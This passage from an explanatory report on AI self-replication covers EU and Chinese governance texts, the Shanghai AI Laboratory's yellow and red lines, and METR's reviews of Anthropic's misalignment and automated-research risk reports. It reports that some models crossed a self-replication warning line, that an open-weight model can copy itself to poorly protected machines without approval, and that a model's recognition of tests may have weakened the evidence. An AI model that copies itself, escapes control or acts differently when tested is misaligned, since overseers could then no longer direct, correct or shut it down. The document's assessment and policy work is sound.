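European and Chinese texts treat replication as more central because they are organised around whether people stay in control. The EU's code of practice names four risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists self-replication among its possible causes. Developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and must justify them to the EU's AI Office, but the code doesn't set a level of replication at which they must stop. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law, and the Act's preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves.

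China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. The framework guides companies and standards writers but isn't a law. China's binding measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with content, training data and users' rights.

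In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed a framework that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. In the laboratory's first tests, no model crossed a red line. Most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication, but some reasoning models crossed it.

The strictest proposal came from a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who met in Beijing in March 2024. They wrote in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Open-weight models already violate the literal wording, since Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself to poorly protected machines without human approval. A ban on the ability to self-copy would have to cover models that millions of people can already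 download. A ban on running such a system unsupervised would be easier to justify, although a government could enforce it only where it could find the machines.

### Why assessors rate today's risk as low

In 2026, Anthropic's reports on its own models and METR's reviews of them were the most detailed public judgements of how dangerous current models were. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened some of the evidence, and it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use.

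In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR responded on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

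The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it wasn't an independent investigation of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

The reason given for the low rating matters more here than the rating itself. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, a more capable model might be almost as safe behind the same safeguards. If limited capabilities kept it low, the rating applies only to the models METR considered, and every new model needs a new judgement. In that case, tests of whether a model can get out, stay out and support itself become more useful, because they measure some of the limits that the judgement relies on. This is a reason to keep running them even if escape itself is thought to add little to the danger.

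Those tests can't provide a complete assessment, though. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI will work against human control. Cotra also says that companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that readers can judge the conclusions for themselves. Cotra works at METR, which would do some of these investigations, but the proposal would also make METR's own mistakes easier to catch.

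METR had already found such a problem in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) pointed out that the survey was small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

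Automated research and misalignment are now the dangers that these assessors watch most closely. Automated research does not require the AI to escape, since the AI would do the work on the company's own servers with the company's encouragement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much more access to internal data and published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
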